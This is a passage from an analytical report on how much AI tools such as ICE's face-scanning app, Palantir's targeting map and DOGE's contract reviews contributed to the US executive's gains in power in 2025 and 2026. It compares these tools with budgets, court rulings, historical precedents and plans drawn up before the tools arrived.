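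When DHS announced the record totals, Secretary Markwayne Mullin credited Trump's leadership and said ICE had been "unleashed". Marc Rosenblum, who used to oversee the department's statistics, credited record resources, doubled staffing and help from other agencies. Neither mentioned AI in the remarks that KJZZ and CBS News quote. Mullin may have left AI out because he preferred to credit the president, but Rosenblum had no such reason.

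### The face-scanning app

Mobile Fortify is the tool most likely to have affected enforcement on the street. An officer points a phone at someone's face or fingertips, or photographs an identity document. The app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that polices the border, whose matching software compares them with records on file. The officer sees possible matches with names and other details. According to DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, an entry in the department's 2025 inventory of AI uses, the app became operational on May 20, 2025, and the Japanese company NEC is CBP's supplier.

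In an email logged by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE told its deportation officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". Officers often meet such people in neighborhood raids, but rarely at check-ins or in jails. Before the app, officers could question a stranger, ask for papers, or detain the person and take fingerprints at an office. These methods all take longer, and detaining someone for fingerprinting normally requires grounds for an arrest. With the app, officers can check a whole line of people outside a hardware store in the time it once took to question a few.

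The best public figure for use of the Mobile Fortify app comes from a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago against DHS over its agents' tactics, announced in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Files Lawsuit Against Trump Administration* (2026). The complaint alleges that DHS had used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, according to Biometric Update. ICE made roughly 1,000 arrests a day, or over 200,000 in those seven months. Even if every scan had been of a different person whom ICE then arrested, the app would have played a part in only about half of those arrests.

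The true share must be lower. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that agents also scanned protesters, and the complaint alleges they scanned people they had no particular reason to suspect. Some of those scans presumably cleared citizens or legal residents, who might otherwise have spent hours in custody. DHS has not published how many scans led to an arrest, a release or no match, so it isn't possible to say how many people ICE would have let go without the app.

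ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. The known evidence doesn't support that confidence. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites a CBP official's testimony that the app returned two different wrong names for the same woman detained in a 2025 raid in Oregon. WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* reports that the app can't confirm identities, a well-known limitation of facial recognition.

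The problem is worse because the databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images. If the software had a one-in-a-million chance of mistaking one stranger for another, comparing a single face with every image would still produce about 1,200 false matches. NEC's error rate may be far lower, and CBP may search fewer images each time, but officers have no published figure for either.

DHS rates Mobile Fortify as "high-impact", which means that its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, under White House budget office rules quoted in Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Officers had been using the app for months when DHS listed the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeal process for ICE's use of it as still in progress. ICE notes that CBP's separate entry covers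 the matching software, which ICE doesn't own, so CBP may have done tests that ICE did not.

People can't decline a face scan, and DHS keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years, according to an internal document obtained by 404 Media. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, June 2026) reported that ICE planned to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. That would make local police more useful to ICE, but ICE would still need them to take part.

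### Palantir's map

Palantir has supplied ICE with data systems for years. In 2025 the two announced a $30 million contract through 2027 for ImmigrationOS, a platform to track immigrants' movements, according to Fortune (2026). Palantir was due to deliver a prototype in September 2025, too late to explain the rise in arrests that spring and summer.

Its targeting software, Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), arrived earlier. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which relied on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, describes a map of people ICE might deport. An officer can open a file on each person and see a "confidence score" for that person's current address. The addresses come from several government sources, including Medicaid. ICE reportedly uses the map to find places where many potential targets live.

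Mapping targets could well change who gets arrested. An officer who sees a cluster of targets at an apartment complex can send a team there instead of going to one person's house, and the team will meet people who were never on the map. Street arrests of people without convictions would then rise even if the software had listed only people with criminal records.

DHS reports in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* that ELITE, which came into use on June 7, 2025, uses language models only to extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. The rest of the system could be an ordinary database with a map interface. Even the confidence score might come from a simple formula that gives more weight to recent addresses, though DHS doesn't explain how it is calculated.

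If that description is complete, the AI part of ELITE contributed little to the fastest-growing group of arrests, those of people with no criminal history. They have no rap sheet for the language model to read, and Medicaid records already list addresses in a separate field. The model would help most with people who have police records, including some with arrests or pending charges but no convictions. The map and the shared records may have mattered much more, and officials got those records through agreements and orders that courts are still reviewing.

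DHS first presumed ELITE was high-impact and then decided it was not, because officers review and validate each lead before acting. FedScoop noted that the 2025 inventory was the first to list Palantir. Neither Palantir nor DHS answered Fortune's questions about how officers use ELITE. The department's account of human review is plausible for a planned arrest, where someone has time to check an address, but it has little bearing on the neighbors agents meet when they get there.

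### License plates, social media and tips

License-plate readers photograph passing cars, convert the plates to text and store them with the time and place. An officer who knows a person's car can see where it has been. Reading the characters involves pattern recognition, but police have used such systems for many years, and ICE was paying for access to a commercial plate database well before 2025.

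The new money let ICE buy more of this kind of surveillance. NDTV lists phone location databases, spyware and drones among ICE's purchases. DHS confirmed that ICE uses facial recognition and other advanced technologies much more than before, and said they help officers identify people, analyze large amounts of data and follow leads faster. DHS has not published measurements to support the claim about speed.

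Human contractors do some of the searching through skip tracing, which debt collectors have long used to find people who moved without leaving an address. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ICE pays companies to verify addresses and take time-stamped photographs of homes and workplaces, using tools that increasingly include AI. Steven Hubbard of the American Immigration Council called the result "a massive AI-assisted surveillance system" aimed at more than a million immigrants. AI may shorten the search for an address, but a person still drives to the house to photograph it, and ICE pays for that work with its larger budget.

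The effect of social media monitoring is harder to assess because there is no public count of arrests that began with a post flagged by software. DHS's inventory includes a tool for analyzing social media, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes a move toward continuous monitoring by contractors. A language model can read posts in many languages at a scale analysts can't match, so it could plausibly lead officers to people they would otherwise have missed.

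ICE also uses a model to sort tips from the public. It writes a short English summary of each tip and suggests a category before an analyst looks at it. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the system, made by Palantir, went into use on May 2, 2025. It probably gets urgent tips to an analyst sooner, but it can't increase the number of tips, and ICE doesn't say whether analysts used to leave many tips unread.

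These systems can also affect people whom ICE isn't trying to deport. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, uses court records from Maine to explain how information that ICE enters about people watching its operations can later reach the CBP officers who screen travelers. Even an ordinary shared database, without AI, can deter people from watching ICE if they expect extra questioning at the border. This weakens a check on ICE agents but doesn't appear in arrest statistics.

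The number of tools grew much more slowly than the number of arrests. Nextgov classified 70 of DHS's AI uses in 2024 as law and justice, including seven that the department had already retired. For 2025, Brookings counted 86 that support law enforcement. The categories changed between years, but DHS already had many such tools before Trump returned to office.

### The recruits

ICE also used AI to sort its own applicants while it was hiring quickly in the fall of 2025. People who had already worked in law enforcement needed four weeks of online training, while everyone else had to take an eight-week course in person. NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026) reported that the tool had put some people in the wrong group.

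The tool apparently reacted to words on a résumé such as "officer", according to Police1, so a loan officer at a bank could qualify for the short course. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* describes the same mistake, also relying on NBC's two unnamed sources. The accounts don't establish how many recruits the mistake affected or whether any of them made an arrest before ICE noticed it.

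If the tool really relied on single words, it worked as a keyword search, whatever ICE called it. The error may have put officers in the field about a month early and so added a few arrests. But the budget law paid for the hiring, and a clerk could have checked the résumés. The mistake is better evidence that the expansion was rushed than that AI made it possible.

### Did arrests rise before the tools arrived?

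They did, though the tools had only just arrived when several other changes took effect.

| Date | AI tools | Other changes and results |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | | Trump orders "total and efficient enforcement" |
| May 2 to June 7, 2025 | Tip sorting, Mobile Fortify and ELITE come into use | ICE begins large city operations in June, starting in Los Angeles |
| Mid-June 2025 | | Detention passes its 2019 record |
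| July 4 to 8, 2025 | | Budget law and no-bond guidance |
| January 2026 | | Detention peaks at over 70,000 |
| February and March 2026 | Mobile Fortify and ELITE already in use | Street arrests fall back |
| Summer 2026 | Plan to extend face scanning to other agencies | Arrests reach new records |

UCLA CNK's *UNSEEN* (2026), a study of ICE arrests of Latinos, found that monthly arrests jumped by 4,400 when the new administration took over. They then rose steadily for much of the year, to more than 33,000 in December 2025. The jump came months before any of the three tools.

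ELITE and Mobile Fortify can't have produced most of the early growth in ICE detention. ICE held around 40,000 people in January 2025, and Vera Institute's *Ten Things We Know from the Latest ICE Detention Data* (2026) found that the total passed the previous record in mid-June. ELITE was then about a week old and Mobile Fortify less than a month old, and detaining that many more people takes much longer.

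The later growth is harder to explain by timing alone, because the tools, the money and the no-bond rule all arrived within about ten weeks. The changes in arrests after January 2026 are more informative. After immigration agents shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, the administration changed the leadership of its operation there and then wound it down. Street arrests across the country fell to roughly their level of the previous September, although officers still had their apps. Arrests later rose to new records under Mullin, whose tactics Kocher describes as less spectacular. Both the fall and the rise followed political decisions, although wider use of the tools may have contributed to the rise.

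The mix of people arrested is also evidence against precise targeting. Blair and Hausman describe ICE as arresting people "more randomly" than before. The Brennan Center found that the share of new detainees with a criminal conviction fell from 63 percent in the two weeks before the inauguration to 31 percent in early October 2025. DHS replies that people with no US criminal record may have committed crimes abroad and that breaking immigration law is reason enough to arrest them. Either way, officers who may arrest anyone without legal status need less help from software than officers looking for particular fugitives.

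ICE filled its new detention beds quickly, which limits how much even a very good tool could add. When a detention center is full, finding one more person mostly changes who gets the next free bed. Mobile Fortify and ELITE may therefore have had a larger effect on which people ICE deported than on how many. If a family's apartment complex appeared as a cluster on the map, that could affect whether the family was deported, but the annual totals would not show it.

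### Student visas and protest

The cancellation of visas over political speech was a much smaller operation, and press reports said AI played a leading part in it. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was starting an AI-assisted program called "Catch and Revoke" to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and find those who appeared to support Hamas. This was separate from the check of 1.3 million students against a police database.

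Later that month the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued. The trial produced a detailed account of how DHS had chosen its targets, and people did the main work. According to Reason (2025), DHS ordered its intelligence office in March to review all 5,000 names on Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators list people they accuse of hostility to Israel. Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, moved about ten analysts, some from counterterrorism and cybersecurity, onto a "tiger team" for the job. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case*, they wrote more than 100 reports on protesters, and the branch referred dozens of cases to the State Department. The official in charge testified that nothing like it had happened before.

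Ten people could have gone through all five thousand names in about two weeks, spending ten minutes on each. Canary Mission had already done the slow part, which was finding the protesters and collecting what they had said. An AI system that read every student's posts might have done similar work, but the government could get the results from Canary Mission's public website.

The analysts' work wasn't careful. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the professors, says the files on five students and scholars repeated unvetted claims from Canary Mission and similar groups. One of the five, Tufts University student Rümeysa Öztürk, had co-written an opinion article criticizing the university's position on investments linked to Israel. Analysts tried to connect her to a banned campus group she didn't belong to. The judge, William Young, called the reasoning "hard to follow".

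Young ruled for the professors on September 30, 2025. In *Deportation Ruling* (2025), he found that officials of the two departments had deliberately acted together to chill the free speech of noncitizens, and noted that the facts were largely undisputed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had defended the revocations by saying nobody has a right to a student visa. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* reported that Young held the limits on free speech to be the same for citizens and noncitizens.

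The reported trial evidence shows that human analysts worked through the Canary Mission list, and the cases that frightened people on campuses came from these analysts. The evidence contains no example of AI choosing a target. It doesn't rule out that "Catch and Revoke" existed, because the trial concentrated on a few prominent cases that DHS had sent to the State Department, and the State Department may have used software on other visa holders.

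Young also found that the government had not tried to deport every noncitizen with pro-Palestinian views. The professors' association, the AAUP, quotes his conclusion that officials meant "to target a few for speaking out" and so intimidate the rest. That strategy depends more on publicity than on scale, and videos of a few arrests can provide the publicity. Reports about AI may still have added to the fear. A student who had read that software was checking tens of thousands of accounts had reason to delete old posts, whether or not anyone ever ran the program.

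## What would have happened without AI?

In most of the cases so far, officials could have reached much the same result without the AI tool. It is harder to say what a whole year without language models or facial recognition would have looked like. Three kinds of evidence help: what the president's team had already planned and had the power to do, what governments managed to do before such tools existed, and which acts of 2025 came before the first reports of AI use.

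### Plans from before the tools

Much of the administration's program was published two years before the inauguration. Project 2025, a 900-page plan for a second Trump term led by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed to "bend or break the bureaucracy to the presidential will". In *The Trump Administration and the US Federal Government Workforce, One Year in*, Baehler (2026) treats it as the blueprint for what followed. The dates are not in dispute, though Baehler is a harsh critic of the cuts.

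Some of the ideas were even older. At the end of his first term, Trump signed an order creating a class of policy jobs without the usual protection against dismissal. Biden revoked it, and Trump restored it on his first day back. OPM expects to move about 50,000 jobs into the new class. The January 2025 resignation offer was modeled on an email that Musk sent to Twitter's staff in 2022 after buying the company.

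Russell Vought, the budget director, brought a plan for withholding money that Congress had appropriated. Trump and his allies had long argued that a 1974 law wrongly took this power from the president. In June 2025, Carrier and Carothers report, Vought threatened Congress with a "pocket rescission", in which the White House asks to cancel money so late in the budget year that it expires before Congress votes. A budget director can withhold an appropriation without reviewing individual grant files.

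Plans show what officials wanted to do, but not that they could have done it. In late 2025, leaders of the Department of Homeland Security told FEMA, the disaster agency, to submit a plan that cut its staff by half. Judge Susan Illston later wrote that the number appeared "as if pulled from thin air", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026). Choosing a target that way doesn't require software to analyze the workforce. But the officials didn't carry out the full cut, and FEMA has since rehired some of the people it let go.

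### Presidential control and the Supreme Court

The administration's legal case rests on the unitary executive theory, and in 2026 the Supreme Court accepted a large part of it. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, the Court held that Congress can't stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The Court reasoned, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so any executive power an official uses belongs to the president. The president can answer for how officials use it only if he can dismiss them. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues people, all of which the Court considers executive.

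The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had protected commissioners from being fired without cause. The three dissenters argued that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's distinct history.

The 2026 ruling came too late to explain the firings of 2025, but the Court had already let them stand in practice. Trump dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions, and members of at least eight agencies sued. When lower courts reinstated two of them, the justices suspended those orders while the cases continued, and the 2026 ruling then made the president's provisional gain permanent.

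The Supreme Court's decision expanding the president's dismissal powers may be the largest lasting gain of the period. Dozens of commissions have similar protections against dismissal, but the president can now probably fire most of their members at will. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reported that Trump said the decision was "greatly increasing Presidential Power at a time when it is most needed". Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, defends the ruling and points out that it gives the power to any president, not just this one. AI played no part in this gain, and a president needs only a letter to fire a commissioner.

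Courts have not yet extended the doctrine to ordinary civil servants. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the administration couldn't fire career staff on the president's constitutional authority alone. Accepting its argument, he wrote, would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner 2026, in *Judge*). But existing laws give presidents a great deal of control over the workforce. The Supreme Court also sided with the administration three times in 2025, letting agencies keep probationary employees off the payroll (April 8), plan mass layoffs (July 8) and leave 1,400 Education Department workers without jobs (July 14) while the lawsuits continued.

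Two of Trump's orders in 2025 also ended collective bargaining for about a million federal workers. In February 2026 an appeals court threw out a ruling that had restored bargaining rights for thousands of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Voids Order Restoring Federal Union Contracts* (2026).

### Congress

Trump's party held both houses of Congress. Baehler argues that most Republican members put loyalty to the president above protecting Congress's own powers, even when he cancelled spending they had approved. A supporter could answer that the members agreed with the cancellations, and that voters had given them a majority to make some cuts.

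Congress could still act when enough members wanted to. Its spending bills for 2026 rejected almost all of the deepest cuts Trump had requested, and the foreign aid bill contained $50 billion, $19 billion more than he asked for. When Congress paused layoffs in November 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California enforced the pause against the administration in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Enjoining Reductions in Force*. So for most of 2025, the administration didn't need to move faster than Congress, because Congress wasn't trying to stop it.

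| Cause | What it explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Project 2025 and first-term plans | The drive to weaken job protection and control the civil service | How quickly agencies could act |
| Vought's budget office | Withheld funds and pressure on Congress over spending | Which individual grants and contracts ended |
| Presidential control doctrine and Supreme Court orders | Firings of commissioners, and layoffs during lawsuits | Firings of career staff for political reasons |
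| A Congress held by the president's party | Money for immigration enforcement, and little resistance to cancelled spending | How ICE found the people it arrested |

This evidence is strongest for acts that needed little more than a signature. It is much weaker for work that required officials to sort thousands of files or identify strangers, where AI was most likely to have made a difference.

### The staff cuts of the 1990s

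Bill Clinton's government shed about as many employees as Trump's, though it took much longer. In February 1993, Clinton ordered agencies with more than 100 employees to cut at least 4 percent of their civilian positions over three years (Sherman, 2025). In 1994, Congress passed a law that lowered the ceiling on executive branch positions in stages, from 2.08 million to 1.88 million by 1999. The law also let agencies outside the Defense Department pay employees up to $25,000 to leave (Bowling, *Federal Downsizing*, 1996).

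Between January 1993 and March 1996, civilian employment in the executive branch, excluding the Postal Service, fell by 230,500, or about 6,100 a month. GAO's *Federal Downsizing* credits buyouts with keeping layoffs low. Pew's figure for 2025 is a net loss of nearly 238,000, or about 19,800 a month, more than three times the earlier rate.

AI doesn't explain why the 2025 offer went out faster than Clinton's buyouts. After Clinton's order, agencies outside Defense waited more than a year, until March 1994, for a law that let them offer buyouts. In 2025 OPM emailed its offer eight days after the inauguration, without asking Congress. Skipping the vote saved more time than any software could have. Clinton's reviewers also went through the government function by function and took proposals to Congress, which rejected some of them. The 2025 offer went out without such a review.

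The comparison is imperfect because the government of 2025 also had email, electronic personnel files and thirty years of better computers. It supports the narrower conclusion that a government can lose a tenth of its staff without AI, and can do so faster if it doesn't wait for anyone's consent.

### Hungary and Turkey

Elected leaders abroad weakened the checks on their power well before language models existed. Viktor Orbán took office in Hungary in May 2010. By the end of that year, his party had filled important agencies with loyalists, weakened the Constitutional Court, shrunk the legislature, ended funding for civil society groups and passed restrictions on the media.

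Turkey's path was slower. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan came to power promising democratic reform and membership of the European Union, and foreign governments praised his early years. He then attacked the courts on issues where much of the public agreed with him, which helped lead to the 2010 referendum that changed how judges were appointed. A second referendum in 2017 weakened parliament and created a very powerful presidency.

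These cases are only weak evidence about what Trump could have done without AI, because he couldn't change the constitution as Orbán and Erdoğan did. Brazil is in some ways a closer match. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019, attacked the courts in similar language but never turned those attacks into structural change. He achieved less without AI, as one would expect if Trump's gains had depended on it, but there are simpler explanations. Carrier and Carothers note that Brazil's executive already had weak internal oversight, so Bolsonaro had less to gain by dismantling it.

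The United States stands out for its speed. Carrier and Carothers find that Trump did in weeks what took Orbán's government months, and that measures to control the executive workforce like those of Trump's early days took about a year in Hungary. Of everything in the comparison, this speed best supports the view that AI drove the expansion. However, these measures were mostly orders, dismissals and funding freezes, which Trump issued on several fronts at once. Their dates can be compared with when the AI tools arrived.

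### Which acts came before AI?

The first public report of DOGE using AI to look for cuts was a Washington Post story about the Education Department, published on February 6, 2025. The Daily Herald reprinted it as *Elon Musk’s DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI*. Two people told the Post that DOGE staff were using AI software on Microsoft's cloud service to review the department's contracts, grants and travel expenses. The department said there was "nothing inappropriate or nefarious going on".

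The software must have been in use somewhat earlier. DOGE had access to some of the department's data by the end of January, so it is unclear whether the software was already in use in the last days of that month. The table combines dates from earlier sections with dates from Baltimore Fishbowl's *Timeline milestones from Trump’s first 100 days*, Good Morning America and other accounts of the period.

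| Date in 2025 | Act | Before or after the first reported AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Creation of DOGE, hiring freeze, pause on foreign aid | Before |
| January 22 | Diversity staff sent on leave | Before |
| January 24 | Dismissal of 17 inspectors general | Before |
| January 27 | Freeze on federal funding | Before |
| January 28 | Resignation offer | Before, though AI reportedly sorted the replies |
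| By January 31 | DOGE claims $1 billion in cuts to diversity contracts | Probably before |
| Early February | Push to close USAID | Same week, with no AI reported |
| February 11 | Order for large-scale layoffs | After, with no known role for AI |
| February 18 | Order on independent agencies | After, with no known role for AI |
| February 20 | About 6,700 dismissals at the IRS | After, with no known role for AI |
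| February 25 | VA goes ahead with its first contract cancellations | After, but three weeks before VA's tool |
| April 2 | Humanities grants cancelled | After, with ChatGPT choosing about half |

The January contract claim comes from *DOGE Recap* (Panettieri, 2025). AI's role in choosing what to cut is well documented only for the last act in the table, which is also one of the smallest.

Early on, the obstacle to DOGE at the Treasury was one official's legal objection, which a better tool would not have removed. On January 24, the department's chief of staff told senior officials to give DOGE access to the payment systems so that it could freeze payments to USAID. David Lebryk, the acting secretary, refused because he didn't think the Treasury could legally stop a payment that an agency had certified, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Agency Breakdown Treasury Department* (2026).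 Lebryk retired a week later, and DOGE got its access.

Timing can show that a tool didn't cause an earlier act, provided that nobody was secretly using it sooner, but it can't show that the tool caused a later one. Timing is also better evidence about decisions than about how they were carried out. Trump ordered the layoffs and the contract reviews within weeks, but agencies spent months carrying them out and could have used AI at any point.

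### Could a small gain in speed have been enough?

Even if all of this is true, a modest tool can still matter by letting an agency finish before a judge can stop it, as in the example of the invented grant office. Whether that happened in 2025 depends on how often courts stepped in and how long they took.

Courts intervened often. By November 19, 2026, opponents had filed 1,000 cases against the administration's policies, according to *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026). Plaintiffs won some relief in 66 percent of the cases with a ruling. But the government won 51 percent of those about its own structure and personnel, according to *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026), which used the same count. The figures treat temporary orders as wins, and they partly reflect which cases people chose to bring.

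Lasting wins were much rarer in the first year. Baehler reviewed 165 cases on the federal workforce as of mid-January 2026 and found that courts had given plaintiffs more than a temporary block in only 14. Another 55 were still waiting for a ruling.

When the Supreme Court intervened, it usually sided with the government. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* counted 21 orders out of 27 in the administration's favor during its first year. The government chooses which cases to take to the justices, so it probably picked its stronger ones. In June 2025 the Court barred district judges from issuing nationwide injunctions, which SCOTUSblog said made it much harder for courts to stop unlawful actions.

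| Act | How long before a court acted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Probationary dismissals, February 2025 | About three weeks after the IRS dismissals | Supreme Court suspended the order to rehire on April 8 |
| Closure of USAID, from early February 2025 | About six weeks | Appeals court suspended the order ten days later |
| Layoff order, February 11, 2025 | 87 days | Supreme Court lifted the block on July 8 |
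| Student record terminations, April 2025 | About three weeks | Government restored the records |
| Humanities grants, April 2, 2025 | 13 months to a final ruling, after a temporary block | NEH began restoring grants |

TRT World's *Big blow to Trump as California court orders reinstatement* covers the ruling on probationary staff, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Must Halt Mass Layoffs of Federal Workers, Judge Rules* (2025) covers the ruling on layoffs. The USAID dates come from *Does the Unitary Executive Theory Legitimize DOGE?*, an essay in a student law review. It argues that even if the president may control every official, unitary executive theory can't justify letting Musk run agencies, because the Senate never confirmed him.

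Because courts act slowly, the government would also have had time to work without AI. At the NEH, ChatGPT saved two days of reading. That could have mattered only if a judge had stepped in during those days, but nobody sued until weeks later. AI has no known role in the other cases in the table.

Moving fast did help the administration. The IRS dismissed about 7,300 probationary employees in February 2025 and told them in May that they could return, but only 3,000 did. Baehler cites the Treasury's inspector general, who found that nearly all of the dismissals had been improper. The agency lost more than half of these employees without establishing that it could fire them. It moved quickly by sending standard letters without reviewing performance, and more than half of the employees had no performance rating to review.

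Courts have also ruled against several of the administration's larger claims since then. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump send National Guard troops to the Chicago area, and in February 2026 it struck down his emergency tariffs, about ten months after he imposed them (Malay Mail's *From tariffs to immigration raids* (2026) summarizes both). In October 2026 a judge blocked the Agriculture Department from closing offices and moving thousands of employees, according to Raw Story's *Judge slams brakes on Trump’s ‘unlawful’ plan to uproot thousands* (2026). But Eakin's *Top 5 Immigration Court Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports that the administration mostly won on immigration in the first half of 2026, except in its attempt to end birthright citizenship.

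The argument about speed is most convincing for street arrests. An officer with a face-scanning app can identify and arrest someone within minutes, before any court could intervene. A judge can order a release later, but by then the person may have spent weeks in detention or agreed to leave the country.

### A grade for each area

The ranges below are judgements rather than measurements of how much of each change in 2025 would not have happened without AI. They exclude cuts that officials made because they expected AI to take over the work later, since there is too little evidence to estimate how much that expectation contributed.

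| Area | What the share refers to | AI's main role | Judged share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Net loss of employees | Convenience | 0–1% | High |
| Contracts | Contracts ended | Faster sorting, and perhaps wider reach | 0–15% | Moderate for VA, low elsewhere |
| Grants | Grants ended | Chose many, changed few outcomes | 0–10% | Moderate for NEH, low elsewhere |
| Records | New access to and matching of records | None documented | 0–2% | Fairly high |
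| Enforcement | Additional ICE arrests | Wider reach, and necessary for some identifications | 1–15% | Low |

For staff, even 1 percent would mean about 2,400 people who left only because of AI, and there is no documented case of one.

The upper figure for contracts comes from the 14 percent estimated at VA. The lower figure allows for the possibility that VA had picked all of those contracts before the tool existed. Other agencies are harder to judge. At the Education Department, AI had helped identify dozens of contracts by early February, but one person familiar with the work told the Post that DOGE intended to end every contract that wasn't essential or required by law. Under such a rule, a contract was at risk whether or not a model flagged it.

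The range for grants includes twice the 5 percent estimated at NEH. It excludes the chance, perhaps one in ten, that ChatGPT's written reasons emboldened DOGE to go beyond the staff's own list. NEH is also a small agency, so its figures may not apply elsewhere.

The estimate for records is more certain because courts have examined several of the exchanges in detail. It is slightly above zero because AI may have been used to match records or read documents in ways that haven't been made public.

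AI's effect on enforcement is the most uncertain. In the seven months when agents used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times, ICE made about 150,000 more arrests than it would have at the rate of late 2024. If one scan in ten led to an arrest that officers would not otherwise have made, the app accounts for about 7 percent of the increase, and if one in five did, about 13 percent. Nobody outside the government knows the real proportion. ELITE's map might add to AI's share, while the limited number of detention beds would reduce it.

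## What evidence would tell the two readings apart?

Better records could replace many of the guesses behind those grades. If AI drove the executive's gain in power, officials should have achieved most in the offices that had AI tools. Results should have improved when a tool arrived and worsened when it was removed, and staff objections should have mattered less, because software could do their work. If ordinary power explains the gain, results should have depended on orders, money, appointments and court rulings, whether or not an office had AI.

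Many of the best-known facts about 2025 fit both readings. For example, plenty of agencies had a chatbot by the end of the year, so we would expect to find officials using them whichever reading is correct.

### Where the predictions differ

| Observation | If AI drove the gain | If ordinary power did | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per official | Jumps when an office gets a tool | Jumps when an order, deadline or new rule arrives | Agencies' case systems, and OPM for staff numbers |
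| Similar agencies with and without tools | Those with tools go further | No consistent gap | AI inventories, and contract and grant databases |
| What happens after staff refuse | Software finishes the work | Work waits until leaders replace or overrule someone | Internal emails, court files, inspectors general |
| Loss of a tool | Output falls until a replacement arrives | Little changes | Agencies' computer logs |
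| Gains that outlast court orders | Officials finish before the judge rules | Higher courts or Congress let the gain stand | Court dockets and litigation trackers |

Output per official is easy to calculate, but it can rise for reasons other than AI. ICE's arrests grew about twice as fast as its staff, but its leaders had also dropped the rules on whom to leave alone, and local police were helping. Exact dates for scans and arrests would help separate the effect of AI from these other causes. DHS keeps the photographs that officers take with the Mobile Fortify app, so it can presumably date each scan, and ICE has already released individual arrest records. If some field offices got the app weeks before others, an analyst could check whether arrests per officer rose first in those offices. For now only the government could do this, because it has not released the scan records.

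The first agencies to adopt AI may have been the most eager to cut contracts, so comparing changes in cancellations is better than comparing totals. Suppose an agency ended 20 contracts a week before it got a language model and 50 a week afterwards, while a similar agency without one went from 20 to 45. The model would account for about 5 of the first agency's 30 additional weekly cancellations, and whatever increased cancellations at both agencies would account for the rest.

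The closest available comparison is between VA and Homeland Security, which ended almost the same number of contracts, although reporters have documented a language model only at VA. That favors the ordinary-power reading, but it is only one comparison, and nobody has published weekly figures for both agencies. The government's AI inventories can't reliably identify more pairs because they leave out tools that DOGE deployed itself, so an agency that appears to have managed without AI may have used it.

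Staff refusals should be a sharper test, because theories of AI and power concentration largely concern leaders no longer needing other people's cooperation. At the Treasury and Social Security, DOGE got access only after people who objected had left, and at the humanities endowment it overruled the acting chairman. In each case, leaders still had to deal with a person who objected. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect leaks to become rarer once software does the work, but people leaked VA's list of contracts, the code of its AI tool and ICE's internal documents. Both the handling of objections and the leaks look like the ordinary exercise of power.

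But when software does a job from the start, nobody gets the chance to refuse it or resign in protest. To find such cases, an inspector general would have to ask which tasks had moved from staff to software and whether the staff had objected beforehand.

The fact that a gain outlasted a court order proves little on its own. A cut can last because software helped officials finish before the judge ruled, or because a higher court suspended the ruling. The dates usually show which, and several of the largest cuts of 2025 lasted because of the Supreme Court. In a more recent example, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the full D.C. Circuit left in place a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportation, although four judges said the government's own disclosures had made the facts behind that ruling out of date. Officials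 can also disobey a court order, which needs no software either. The legal publication Lawfare tracks government non-compliance in habeas corpus cases, in which detainees challenge their detention.

### When agencies lost Claude

There is no well-documented case from 2025 of an agency suddenly losing an AI tool, but many agencies lost one in 2026. On February 27, Trump ordered every agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records how quickly agencies complied. The same day, OPM blocked Claude, and GSA suspended it on USAi, a service that offers AI models to other agencies. VA suspended access on March 3, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of that week. Homeland Security's leaders ordered that firewalls block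 Claude for all the department's users. The health department told employees on March 2 to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

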